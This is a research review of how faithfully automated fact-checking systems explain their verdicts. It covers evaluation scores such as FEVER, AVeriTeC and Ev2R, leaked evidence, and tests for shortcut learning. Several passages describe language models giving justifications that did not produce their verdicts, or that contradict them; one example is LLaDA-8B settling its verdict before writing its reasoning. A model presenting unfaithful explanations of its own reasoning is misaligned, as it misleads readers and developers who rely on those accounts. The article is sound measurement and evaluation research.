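# Right answer for the wrong reason: the faithfulness of explanations produced by automated fact-checking systems

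## What it means to be right for the wrong reason

Automated fact-checking is the use of software to judge whether a claim is true. Journalists at organisations such as PolitiFact do this work by hand, and a single claim can take them several hours or days, which is much of the reason for automating it. An automated fact-checker returns a *verdict*, a label such as "supported", "refuted" or "not credible". Many systems also return an *explanation*, such as a set of cited passages, some highlighted words, a written justification or a trace of steps. A system is right for the wrong reason if its verdict is correct but the explanation is unsound, or if the explanation is sound but had nothing to do with how the system reached the verdict.

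### From a claim to an explanation

*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2022) divides the task into claim detection, evidence retrieval, verdict prediction and justification production. *Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2024) follows one claim, "The director of the film 'Legend' is English," through most of these stages.

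Claim detection picks out the sentences worth checking. One test is whether the public would want to know if the claim is true. Another is whether readily available evidence could settle it, which rules out "I woke up at 7 am today". The claim about *Legend* easily passes the second test, but perhaps passes the first less easily.

Evidence retrieval then searches trusted sources for *evidence*, meaning passages, documents or earlier fact-checks that bear on the claim. In the example it returns two snippets. One names Brian Helgeland as the director of *Legend*, and the other gives his only citizenship as American. Neither is enough alone, so verdict prediction compares the claim with both and returns "false". Justification production then generates the explanation that Helgeland, who directed the film, is American and not English.

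Even this claim is ambiguous, because Helgeland's 2015 film *Legend* shares its title with a 1985 film whose director, Ridley Scott, is English. A system that retrieved a page about the older film would return the opposite verdict and have good evidence for it. Guo and colleagues prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" for this sort of reason, because many systems never assess the evidence itself, and their verdicts only describe whether the retrieved evidence supports or contradicts the claim. Below, the claim refers to the 2015 film, and the correct verdict is "refuted".

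Fact-checking systems connect the explanation to the verdict in different ways, although the order of the steps suggests that the explanation comes last and reports on the earlier ones. Eldifrawi and colleagues distinguish four designs. Some systems use separate modules for the verdict and the explanation, and these exchange no information. Some predict the verdict and pass it to the module that writes the explanation. Some produce both at once with a single model. The rest split the claim into parts, check each part against the evidence and derive the verdict from the results.

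In the notation of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), x is the input (here the claim and its evidence), y is the verdict and z is the explanation. A predict-then-explain system draws y from p(y | x) and then z from p(z | x, y). The verdict is fixed before the explanation exists, so the explanation cannot have influenced it. The explanation might still accurately describe how the system reached the verdict, but nothing in the set-up ensures that it does. An explain-then-predict system draws z from p(z | x) and then y from p(y | x, z), so the explanation can influence the verdict. It doesn't have to, though, because x is still available and the model may get y from x alone.

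### Plausible, grounded, faithful

An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces a human reader. It is *grounded* if the evidence it cites supports it. It is *faithful* if it accurately describes what produced the verdict.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the standard reference for separating plausibility from faithfulness. One of its examples is a text generator trained on human-written explanations and attached to a classifier. The generator learns how people justify such decisions, so its output will probably be convincing, but nothing guarantees that it has anything to do with the classifier. Another example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because the judge would act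 on a reason the model never used.

Asking people whether an explanation is faithful doesn't work, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Human ratings measure plausibility. Measuring whether people make better decisions with the explanation than without it doesn't test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with these highlights, because the nicer-looking ones go with correct answers, even though the highlighted text played no part in any answer. Sun makes the related point that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness tests a proxy. Groundedness is much easier to check, because it requires only the explanation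 and the cited passages, not any knowledge of the model.

Many authors write "faithful" when they mean "grounded". In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) found both senses in research on systems that answer questions with citations. Some of that work uses the word for whether the cited document supports the answer, and some for whether the document influenced it. In fact-checking, Eldifrawi and colleagues use "faithfulness" in a third sense, for consistency between the verdict and the justification. A report of high faithfulness could therefore mean any of the three, and readers can only tell which from the paper's definition.

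Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and causally affected it. That definition suits citations, but it has no category for a system that accurately reports a bad reason. This case is worth distinguishing in fact-checking, because an attentive reader may notice that the reason is bad.

Treating the two properties separately gives eight combinations of verdict and explanation. The examples below are invented, and all concern the claim about the director of *Legend*.

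| Explanation | Verdict right ("refuted") | Verdict wrong ("supported") |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded and faithful | The system retrieves the passages on Helgeland's film and his citizenship, derives "refuted" from them and cites both. | The system retrieves a page on the 1985 film, derives "supported" from Ridley Scott's nationality and cites the page. |
| Grounded, not faithful | The system returns "refuted" because most claims containing "English" in its training data were false. It then finds and cites the two Helgeland passages. | The system returns "supported" because of some other word in the claim. It then finds and cites the page on the 1985 film. |
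| Faithful, not grounded | The system retrieves a passage about Helgeland's Academy Award, treats the award as proof that he is American, and gives that as its reason. | The system retrieves a passage about filming in London, treats it as proof that the director is English, and gives that as its reason. |
| Neither | The system returns "refuted" because of the word "English" and cites a passage about filming in London. | The system returns "supported" because of some other word in the claim and cites a passage about ticket sales. |

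Accuracy registers only which column a case falls in. Checking the explanation against its evidence would expose the Academy Award and the irrelevant passage about London. It would not expose the system that went by the word "English" and looked up the Helgeland passages afterwards, because the output of that system is identical, word for word, to the output of one that worked from the passages. To tell those two apart, someone has to experiment on the system. (Wallat and colleagues meet the same problem with citations and call it post-rationalisation.)

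The yes-or-no entries are a simplification, since a real verdict might rest partly on the cited passage and partly on a telltale word. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation only ever approximates the computation it describes, so it won't match the computation for some inputs, and a determined critic can find a counter-example to any method. They prefer to ask *how* faithful explanations are for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

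### Three failures that share the name

**The explanation cites irrelevant or misread evidence.** This is the Academy Award case, and probably what most people mean by "right for the wrong reason". *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) includes a "Right for Wrong Reason" test, in which a language model must answer a question correctly but give a deliberately wrong justification, to see whether an evaluating model detects the error.

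Outside such artificial cases, it can be hard to tell a wrong reason from one that is merely different. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) used 84 false health claims that each misrepresent a real study they cite and have a published expert review. They gave three language models each claim and the full study. When a model correctly rated a claim as incorrect, they split its explanation into units, one for each type of fallacy it identified, and compared these with the expert's reasoning. Only 19% of GPT-5's units matched the expert's. But most of the rest passed when checked for support in the study, relevance to the claim and sufficiency for the verdict. This raised the share of acceptable units to about 82%, so counting every mismatch as an error would have badly overstated how often its reasons were wrong.

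18% of GPT-5's units, 20% of Qwen3-32B's and 13% of Claude Opus 4.7's still failed despite a correct verdict. In all three models, reasons that the study supported but that weren't enough to justify the verdict were more common than unsupported reasons. These rates are rough because the same three models scored relevance and sufficiency, and the researcher who re-checked support by hand knew which model had written what.

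**The explanation is sound but did not produce the verdict.** *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) reports something like this in LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion language model, which starts with every position of the output blank and fills positions in over many steps, in any order. Devasier ran the model on 500 real-world claims, with the evidence supplied, and tracked the position that holds the verdict. The verdict settled within the first few steps, well before the justification was complete, even when the prompt asked for the justification first. The finished text can therefore present the verdict as the conclusion of an argument that the model completed only after the verdict had settled.

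The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the justification had no effect on the verdict. When Devasier fixed the justification in advance and let the model fill in only the verdict, the quality of the justification made a large difference to accuracy. LLaDA-8B can evidently use a justification, but in normal operation it usually reaches its verdict before it has a justification to use.

**The explanation supports a different verdict from the one given.** *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The system retrieved a sentence saying that the holiday does honour them. The language model acting as judge marked the sentence as refuting the claim and concluded "refuted" in its written reasoning, but entered "supported" in the verdict field. A later validation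 step found no passage that justified that label and replaced it with "not enough information", which was also wrong.

Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten judge models identical evidence for 293 claims. In 27 cases, spread over eight of the models, the verdict was the opposite of the one supported by every passage the model had rated with confidence. That is about one judgement in a hundred. In 19 of the 27, the passages pointed to the correct label, so the reasoning was right and the verdict wrong. At most eight can have been correct verdicts with a contrary explanation, so these models were rarely right for the wrong reason in this way. Such contradictions may well be more frequent in designs with separate modules for verdict and explanation, where Eldifrawi and colleagues regard them as a known weakness. They are also the easiest of these failures to detect, because one only has to compare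 the verdict with the explanation.

### Why a wrong reason matters when the verdict is right

The most practical worry is that the same faulty reasoning can produce wrong verdicts on other claims. Suppose the system that treats an Academy Award as proof of American nationality has to check whether the director of *Slumdog Millionaire* is English. Danny Boyle is English and won an Academy Award for that film, so the rule that gave the right verdict on *Legend* would lead the system to reject a true claim.

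A model can easily learn rules like this if they happen to work on its training data. Researchers use the term *shortcut* for such a rule, which predicts the verdict without any checking of facts. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) gives an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. Verdict prediction does something similar with a claim and its evidence. Models that received only the second text still scored decently, even though they couldn't see the text it was supposed to follow from. Lyu and colleagues note that a model can therefore solve the dataset without learning the task.

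Fact-checkers publish their reasons because, as Guo and colleagues note, a bare "false" often fails to persuade anyone. The explanation may therefore affect readers more than any other part of the output. A reader who concludes that Helgeland must be American because he has an Oscar holds a true belief based on a bad argument, and may use that argument again. An unfaithful explanation may teach the reader nothing false about Helgeland, but it misrepresents how the system works and so gives the reader more confidence in the next verdict than is justified. Sun adds that unfaithful explanations can obscure how a model fails. A developer who sees the right passages under every verdict has little reason to look for a rule about the word "English".

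Accuracy doesn't reveal any of this, because it measures only the share of verdicts that match the reference label. Ghafoor and colleagues found that a model can reach correct verdicts without being given evidence. GPT-5 rated false claims as incorrect 74.6% of the time when given the full study and detailed instructions, and 84.9% of the time when given no study and relying only on its training. (All 84 claims were false, so a program that always answered "incorrect" would have scored 100%.) Error analysis, in which developers examine wrong verdicts to find their causes, also misses these cases because the verdicts are correct. In *Linked Credibility Reviews for Explainable Misinformation Detection*, Denaux and Gomez-Perez (2020) had to examine the correct labels from their fact-checker, acred, to notice that some had incorrect explanations.

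## Scoring the verdict and its evidence together

A simple remedy is to count a correct verdict as a success only if the system also returned the right evidence. This requires a dataset in which people have recorded the right evidence for each claim.

### The FEVER score

In 2018, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues introduced FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), a dataset of 185,445 short claims about facts in Wikipedia. Annotators wrote the claims from Wikipedia sentences and altered many of them, for example by negating them or swapping one person for another. Annotators who didn't know the source sentence then labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". For "supported" and "refuted" claims, they also selected the sentences that justified the label.

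A minimal group of sentences that settles a claim is an evidence set. One claim is that the Rodney King riots happened in the US county with the most inhabitants. It needs a set of two, because one sentence places the riots in Los Angeles County and another gives the county's rank by population. Some claims have several alternative sets. The FEVER score, as Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) define it in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*, is

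FEVER score = (1/N) × Σ cᵢeᵢ

where N is the number of claims and the sum runs over all of them. The term cᵢ is 1 if the verdict on claim i matches the reference label, and 0 otherwise. The term eᵢ is 1 if the submitted sentences include at least one complete evidence set for the claim, and 0 if they include none or only part of one. If the reference label is "not enough info", eᵢ is always 1, since there is nothing to cite. Irrelevant extra sentences carry no penalty.

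Without eᵢ, the formula is accuracy. The gap between accuracy and the FEVER score is therefore the share of claims on which a system had the right verdict but no complete evidence set. Thorne and colleagues' baseline retrieved the five documents most similar in wording to the claim, picked five sentences from them, and gave these to a model that predicted the verdict. Its accuracy was 50.91% and its FEVER score was 31.87%. The difference is 19.04 points, so about 37% of its correct verdicts lacked a complete evidence set.

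The share must be higher among "supported" and "refuted" verdicts, because correct "not enough info" verdicts pass automatically. For example, if those made up 20 of the 50.91 points, the share among the rest would be 62%.

Better systems had a much smaller gap. In the competition that followed, the winning team, UNC-NLP, had an accuracy of 68.21% and a FEVER score of 64.21%, so only about 6% of its correct verdicts lacked a complete evidence set. Among lower-scoring teams, the evidence requirement changed the ranking. GESIS Cologne was more accurate than Ohio State University (54.15% against 50.12%) but had the lower FEVER score (40.77% against 43.42%).

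The exemption for "not enough info" is a weakness. FEVER's annotators had instructions to use that label for "Shakira is Canadian", even though Wikipedia describes her as Colombian, because she might hold both citizenships. A system that gives this label gets full credit whether it found the Wikipedia sentence and recognised that it doesn't settle the matter or failed to find anything about Shakira. The three labels were equally common in the test set, so a program that always answered "not enough info" would have scored 33.33%, beating eight of the competition's 23 entries.

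### Real-world claims and approximate matching

FEVER can require exact sentences because all its evidence comes from Wikipedia. Journalists check claims against the whole web, where many pages may contain the same fact in different words. In *AVeriTeC*, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) adapted the rule to this setting. They collected 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated, and had annotators break each investigation into questions and answers, with each answer supported by a web page. Another annotator then reached a verdict from the questions and answers alone. If the two annotators' verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the process, and the team discarded the claim if the verdicts still differed.

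AVeriTeC has four labels: "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The last includes claims that are technically true but leave out important context. Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024) give an example in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*: "The USA has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years." The reference answers are that emissions were 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 and 6,472.3 million in 2017, and that they rose again in 2018.

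To compare a system's questions and answers with the reference ones, the original rule used METEOR, a measure of word overlap. The evidence score is

u = (1/n) × max Σ m(sⱼ, rⱼ)

where r₁ to rₙ are the reference question-and-answer pairs, sⱼ is the submitted pair matched with rⱼ, and m is the METEOR score for the two. The maximum is over all ways of matching submitted pairs to reference pairs one to one. A reference pair with no match contributes 0. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best matching, hence the name Hungarian METEOR. Evidence is adequate if u is at least 0.25, and the AVeriTeC score is the share of claims with both a correct verdict and adequate evidence. No label is exempt.

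That threshold is low. Suppose a system finds the emissions figures for 2007 and 2017, with a METEOR score of 0.4 for each, but misses the rise in 2018. Then u is 0.8/3, or about 0.27, and the evidence passes without the fact that makes the claim misleading. But a higher threshold would reject a lot of good evidence. When two sets of annotators worked independently on the same 100 claims, their questions and answers scored only 0.22 against each other on average, so typical human evidence would already fall short of 0.25.

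Even this rough rule exposed some bad evidence behind correct verdicts. Schlichtkrull and colleagues asked ChatGPT, without a search engine, about the claim that a cup of dandelion greens has 535% of the daily recommended vitamin K and 112% of the vitamin A. It correctly answered "supported", but cited a US Department of Agriculture statement that doesn't exist and gave that statement's vitamin A figure as 338%, not 112%. On verdicts alone, ChatGPT did better than the AVeriTeC baseline, with an F1 score averaged over the labels of 0.39 against 0.23. When evidence was also required, it did worse, at 0.10 against 0.15, although some of the answers that lost it credit were correct alternatives to the reference answers.

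### From matching words to matching facts

A 2024 competition was based on AVeriTeC, and its organisers asked participants to rate samples of the evidence by hand. The correlation between Hungarian METEOR and the human ratings was 0.005 for coverage of the reference evidence and 0.008 for relevance to the claim. In one case, the submitted evidence contradicted the reference by giving different numbers but still scored high because the wording was similar. In another, evidence that the human rater gave top marks scored low because its answers differed in length and wording. The organisers could also raise their own baseline's score by half a point by submitting each question three times.

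Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024), in *Ev2R*, proposed comparing facts instead of words. A language model splits the retrieved evidence and the reference evidence into single facts and checks each fact against the other side. Precision is the share of retrieved facts that the reference evidence supports. Recall is the share of reference facts that the retrieved evidence supports. The full score is

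Ev2R = 0.5 × F1 + 0.5 × p

where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The term p is the probability that a separate verdict model assigns to the correct label after reading the claim and the retrieved evidence. Its purpose is to give some credit to evidence that differs from the reference but leads to the same verdict.

Akhtar and colleagues tested the measure by altering evidence and comparing the scores. Deleting a large part of the evidence, which should lower the score, reduced Ev2R recall by 59.5% and METEOR by 30.6%. Adding redundant sentences, which should make no difference, reduced Ev2R recall by 0.1% and METEOR by 26.2%.

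The verdict model behind the term p can itself be right for the wrong reason. Akhtar and colleagues point out that such models often rely on superficial patterns such as word overlap. The later competitions use only recall, partly so that systems are not penalized for adding useful background. This prevents the verdict model's shortcuts from affecting the official score, but it also removes the part of Ev2R that was meant to help with alternative evidence.

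### Three years of results

Akhtar, Aly and colleagues switched to Ev2R recall for the second competition (*The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, 2025). A third competition extended the method to claims that combine text with images (Cao, Deng and colleagues, *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, 2026).

| Year | Test claims | Rule for adequate evidence | Winner | Winner's score | Baseline |
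|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 2,200, text only | Hungarian METEOR of at least 0.25 | TUDA_MAI | 63% | 11% |
| 2025 | 1,000, text only | Ev2R recall above 0.5 | CTU AIC | 33.17% | 20.23% |
| 2026 | 352, text and images | Ev2R recall with a threshold of 0.3 | HUMANE | 54.55% | 11.36% |

The fall from 63% to 33% doesn't show that systems got worse, because the 2025 organisers changed the measure, used newer claims, and allowed only models with downloadable weights that could run on a single graphics card in about a minute per claim. The rise in 2026 is just as hard to interpret, because the threshold was lower and the claims were of a different kind. Scores like these are useful for ranking systems within one competition but not much use for comparing systems from different competitions.

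The leaderboards don't list plain accuracy, but *ClaimCheck* (2025) gives it for the two best systems of 2024 on AVeriTeC's 500 development claims. InFact, TUDA_MAI's system, reached 72.4%, and HerO, HUMANE's system, reached 75.2%. On the test claims, with evidence required, InFact scored 63% and HerO 57%. HerO was thus more accurate on the development claims but scored lower on the test claims, where evidence counted. Because the two sets of claims differ, subtracting one figure from the other gives only a rough idea of how many correct verdicts lacked adequate evidence.

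GPT-4o with no evidence was right on 53.2% of the development claims. A program that always answered "refuted" would have done better, because 61% of those claims have that label.

### Valid evidence that nobody annotated

All of these scores treat the annotators' evidence as the standard, but the annotators missed a good deal of evidence. For 1% of FEVER's claims, Thorne and colleagues had expert annotators search Wikipedia, with no suggested time limit, for every sentence that could serve as evidence. The regular annotators had found 72.36% of the evidence that the experts identified. For "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert added 34 sentences, most of them film listings. A system that cited one of those listings would have reached the right verdict for a good reason but received no credit.

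Thorne and colleagues also examined 961 of their baseline's failures by hand. In 274, the verdict was right but the evidence didn't meet the requirement. In 210, the system had retrieved valid evidence that no annotator had recorded. They don't report how many cases belong to both groups, so the 19-point gap between the baseline's two scores overstates, by an unknown amount, how often it reached the right verdict from bad evidence. After the FEVER competition, volunteers reviewed the competing systems' evidence for 618 claims and found 308 new evidence sets.

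The problem is worse on the open web. One annotator might check a claim about South Africa's alcohol consumption by finding that the country ranked ninth of 53 in Africa, and another by finding that the average person drinks 7.1 litres. Both approaches may be reasonable, but neither fact supports the other, so Ev2R recall doesn't help. In the 2025 competition, human raters gave 79% of the evidence samples one of the top two marks for relevance, but gave 41% one of the bottom two marks for coverage of the reference. Relevant evidence isn't always sufficient, but such a large gap suggests that many systems were finding useful material the annotators hadn't used.

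Ev2R improved on METEOR, with correlations of 0.40 for coverage and 0.24 for relevance in 2025. It was less reliable for image-text claims. Cao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 with human ratings of coverage, compared with 0.50 between two human raters. The correlation was only 0.06 for evidence from HUMANE, the winning team. HUMANE had submitted text without images, which human raters often considered enough, but the reference evidence sometimes included the image from the claim.

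### The right passage, left unused

The opposite mistake is to credit a system that returns good evidence but bases its verdict on something else. The FEVER formula multiplies two separate checks, cᵢ and eᵢ, and both can succeed even if the evidence had no influence on the verdict. The system that answers "refuted" because the claim about *Legend* contains the word "English", and then looks up the two passages about Brian Helgeland, would get full marks.

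In the published 2025 results, CTU AIC had a correct verdict and adequate evidence on 40% of the refuted claims, and refuted claims made up 71.9% of the test set. A program that submitted CTU AIC's evidence and answered "refuted" every time would have scored at least 0.40 × 0.719, or about 29%. It would have placed second, ahead of HUMANE's 27.07%, even though its verdict never depended on the claim or the evidence.

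None of the real entries was that crude, but their verdicts sometimes went further than their evidence justified. Before rating the 2024 samples, participants had to choose a verdict from the evidence the system had retrieved. Where they chose "not enough evidence", the system had answered "refuted" 60% of the time and "supported" 12% of the time. Some of these raters may have been too strict. In the other cases, the systems were relying on information memorized in training, a shortcut, or a poor reading of the evidence, and the score doesn't distinguish between these causes. To find out whether a model uses its evidence at all, researchers have to change the evidence and see whether the verdict changes.

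The AVeriTeC score compares a system's answers with the reference but does not check them against the web pages the system cites. The 2024 organisers did this check by hand for the top four teams, using 20 answers from each that an automatic test had failed to confirm. All of TUDA_MAI's answers came word for word from the cited pages. The cited pages supported only 12 of the 20 answers from Dunamu-ml, the fourth-placed team.

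### Leaked evidence

Evidence can also contain the verdict itself. Suppose a system checking the claim about *Legend* retrieves an article in which a fact-checker has already rated the claim false. The system can return "refuted" without working out who directed the film. Its explanation would be grounded, since the article supports the verdict, and faithful, since the verdict was based on the article, even though the system only copied the fact-checker's conclusion.

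Researchers call evidence taken from an existing fact-check leaked evidence. Copying is what users want from a tool that matches claims to existing fact-checks, but it inflates the score in a test of whether a system can check claims itself, because a new claim has no fact-check to copy. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) argue in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* that realistic evidence must be sufficient to refute the claim and must not come from an existing fact-checking article. None of the datasets they surveyed met both conditions. They also showed experimentally that models trained on a large fact-checking dataset relied on leaked evidence.

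To prevent leaks, AVeriTeC restricted annotators to pages published before the claim and barred them from using the fact-checking article itself. About 6% of the answers in the development set still came from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had covered the same claim earlier. For 1,215 of the test claims in the 2024 competition, an error in date formats let later pages into the document collection, including fact-checks of the claims themselves.

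The average score was 0.30 on the test claims affected by the error and 0.27 on the 1,000 unaffected claims. CTU AIC and UPS gained the most, scoring 0.55 and 0.25 on the affected claims, up from 0.45 and 0.15 on the others. Leaks may explain some of the difference, but the affected claims may also have been easier, since SynApSe, which used Google instead of the supplied collection, also scored slightly higher on them. The teams ranked in roughly the same order on both parts, and the organisers concluded that the error had not given any group of participants a major advantage. They have since released a corrected collection.

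Fact-checks removed from the collection can still be in a model's training data. Cao and colleagues excluded fact-checking sites in 2026, but they could not tell whether some systems generated their questions and answers from the retrieved pages or from the model's memory. As a partial test, they split the claims at January 2025, when the training data of the winning team's model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ends. HUMANE scored 53% on the 330 earlier claims and 73% on the later ones. Memorised verdicts would have produced the opposite pattern. Cao and colleagues suggest that evidence on recent events is easier to find, but there were only 22 later claims, of which HUMANE got 16 right.

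## Testing whether a classifier uses the evidence at all

An evaluator can test whether a classifier uses its evidence without knowing how the model works, by altering the input and comparing the outputs. A sensible order is to hide the evidence first, because that takes the least work, then hide the claim, and finally delete the part of the evidence that settles the claim.

The best-known results date from 2019 to 2022 and concern models such as BERT, a small language model by current standards, which researchers trained further on each fact-checking dataset. Large language models can fail the same tests for a different reason: they have already learned the answer from their training data.

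### The claim-only test

In this test, a model gives verdicts on claims without seeing any evidence. If it does much better than guessing, it can predict the labels from patterns in the claims without checking whether the claims are true, and a model that does receive evidence may be relying on the same patterns. If it does no better than guessing, it has found no such patterns.

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT on the claims in FEVER without the evidence. It classified 61.7% of claims correctly, compared with 33.3% for always choosing the same label. NSMN, the leading classifier from the FEVER competition, scored only about 8 points higher with the evidence.

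Schuster and colleagues suspected that certain phrases were giving the labels away. To find them, they ranked phrases by local mutual information:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

Here w is a phrase, l is a label, and p(l | w) is the share of the phrase's occurrences that fall in claims with that label. The logarithm is large when the label is much more likely than usual among claims containing the phrase. The factor p(w, l) stops very rare phrases from dominating the list. The top two-word phrase for "refuted" was "did not", with 83% of its occurrences in refuted claims. "Yet to", "refused to", "failed to" and "unable to" all had shares between 87% and 90%. These phrases are common in refuted claims because annotators often negated sentences to make false claims.

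One of the paper's examples is the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep "failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true until she won in July 2019. A classifier that relies on the phrase "failed to" would have answered "refuted" both before and after her win, though that verdict was correct only afterwards.

BERT might also have used facts from Wikipedia, which was part of its training data. To estimate how much such knowledge helps, Schuster and colleagues trained another model, InferSent, on the claims twice. It scored 57.3% with word representations learned from a large body of text and 54.1% with random ones, which contain no knowledge. Most of its success therefore came from the wording of the claims.

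None of this proves that models with access to evidence rely on the wording. To test that, Schuster and colleagues built a *symmetric test set*. They took a claim and its evidence from FEVER and wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence that state a contrary fact. Pairing each claim with each piece of evidence gives four cases:

| | Evidence: Roth is an English actor and director | Evidence: Roth is an American actor and director |
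|---|---|---|
| Claim: Tim Roth is an English actor | Supported (the original pair) | Refuted |
| Claim: Tim Roth is an American actor | Refuted | Supported |

A classifier that ignores the evidence must give the same answer across each row, so it gets exactly half of the cases right. Knowing that Roth is English doesn't help, because the correct label depends only on the evidence supplied.

The full set has 956 pairs, built from 239 originals that NSMN had judged correctly. NSMN's accuracy was 81.8% on ordinary supported and refuted FEVER claims but 58.7% on the symmetric set. BERT, this time given the evidence, fell from 86.2% to 58.3%. Evidently, these models reached many of their correct verdicts by some means other than comparing the claim with the evidence.

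The telltale phrases may not explain the whole drop in accuracy. When Schuster and colleagues gave more weight to training claims in which a telltale phrase appeared with an unexpected label, BERT's accuracy on the symmetric pairs rose only to 61.6%. The best result for later methods listed in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) was 66%, from a model that scored 84% on ordinary FEVER claims. These methods may remove only some of the shortcuts, or the symmetric pairs may also be harder for other reasons, such as evidence that contradicts what the model learned in training.

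A model with a high claim-only score can still gain from evidence. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa, a refinement of BERT, scored 61.5% on FEVER from claims alone and 88.9% with evidence. On two other datasets, MultiFC and Liar-Plus, RoBERTa did better without the accompanying text, but that text often isn't proper evidence.

### The evidence-only test

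Hiding the claim from a classifier should make fact-checking impossible. Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, tested this on claims from the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes. For evidence, they used the text snippets from the top ten Google results for each claim, excluding results from the site that had supplied the claim. They trained each of three kinds of model on the claims alone, on the snippets alone, and on both together.

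On PolitiFact, BERT's F1 score, averaged over six labels, was 0.36 with only the snippets, 0.29 with both claims and snippets, and 0.28 with only the claims. On Snopes, the three versions scored almost the same. Hansen and colleagues also tested each model on the other site's claims, which gave eight comparisons in all. BERT with only the snippets scored best in four of them, and a model with both claims and snippets scored best in only one.

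A model that never sees the claim can't be checking it. Hansen and colleagues point out that searches for "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat" could return the same evidence, and the model would then have to give both claims the same verdict. The snippets must contain some other clue to the label. A follow-up with the same main title, *Automatic Fake News Detection* (2022), suggests that the models pick up features typical of text about fake news.

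Leaked fact-checks are another possibility. Hansen and colleagues took their data from MultiFC, where other researchers have found many leaks, and filtered out only the claim's own source, so another fact-checker's verdict could have stayed in. The snippets also came from searching for the claim, so they probably repeat much of its wording, and this test doesn't hide the claim completely.

Adding the claim seems to have made BERT use the snippets less. When Hansen and colleagues removed snippets one by one from the BERT version given both the claim and the snippets, its score barely fell, even with none left. The two simpler models lost accuracy quickly, so testing only those would have led an evaluator to the wrong conclusion about BERT.

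### The evidence-removal test

A more precise test is to delete the part of the evidence that settles the claim. A model that was relying on that part should change its verdict to "not enough information". If the verdict stays the same, the model may have been ignoring the evidence, but the remaining text may still be enough to settle the claim, so a person has to check it.

In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) removed parts of the evidence to test whether BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, were using it. They used only claims that all three models had judged correctly with the full evidence. They deleted either a whole sentence or an optional phrase, such as a date or an adverb, so that the rest remained grammatical. For example, one FEVER claim dates the film *Colombiana*'s release to 1 October 2001, while the evidence gives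 1 October 2011. Without the year, the evidence would no longer refute the claim.

Annotators then judged whether enough evidence was left. In 1,000 cases where all three models treated the remaining evidence as sufficient, the annotators disagreed with them in 430. Atanasova and colleagues deliberately sampled equal numbers of cases where the models kept their verdicts, changed them and disagreed with one another, so this isn't the overall failure rate. In 1,000 cases where all three models found the evidence insufficient, the annotators agreed in 972. A changed verdict therefore indicated insufficient evidence much more reliably than an unchanged verdict indicated sufficient evidence.

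The models detected a missing date 63% of the time but a missing adverbial phrase only 21% of the time. They did worst on HoVer, a dataset whose claims require facts from several Wikipedia pages. In 200 HoVer cases, all three models still treated the evidence as sufficient after a sentence was deleted, but annotators found it insufficient in 156 of them. For VitaminC, the figure was only 49 of 200. The VitaminC deletions removed phrases, and its training data pairs similar pieces of evidence with opposite labels, much like the symmetric test set.

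Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the models were using either patterns in the claims or facts remembered from training. The removal test can't distinguish between these, and remembered facts are a much bigger concern for large language models.

### When the model already knows the answer

People usually prompt a large language model to check claims without training it on a dataset's labels, so it is less likely to learn that "did not" goes with "refuted". But its training data may well include text about the claim. The newest claim in AVeriTeC dates from 31 October 2020, and *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) notes that the knowledge of leading models typically extends to 2023 or later.

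Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, tested five models on the same claims with and without the annotators' evidence. On ClimateFEVER, a set of claims about the climate, Llama-3.1-70B was right 83% of the time without evidence and 84% with it. The published recall figures imply that about 72% of these claims have the same label, so always giving that label would score about 72%. On FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER, evidence raised the model's accuracy from 62% to 82%, so the model can use evidence when it needs to. The gain on HoVer was also small, from 58% to 63%, but probably because the model had trouble combining the evidence, since it clearly didn't already know most of the answers.

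To separate memory from wording, *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) tested Qwen3-14B without evidence on 2,554 AVeriTeC claims whose names had been replaced with placeholders. Replacing the names lowered accuracy only slightly, from 71.0% to 67.8%, but the share of supported claims that the model recognised fell from 42% to 13%. The model now answered "refuted" to almost everything, which had little effect on accuracy because most of the claims are false.

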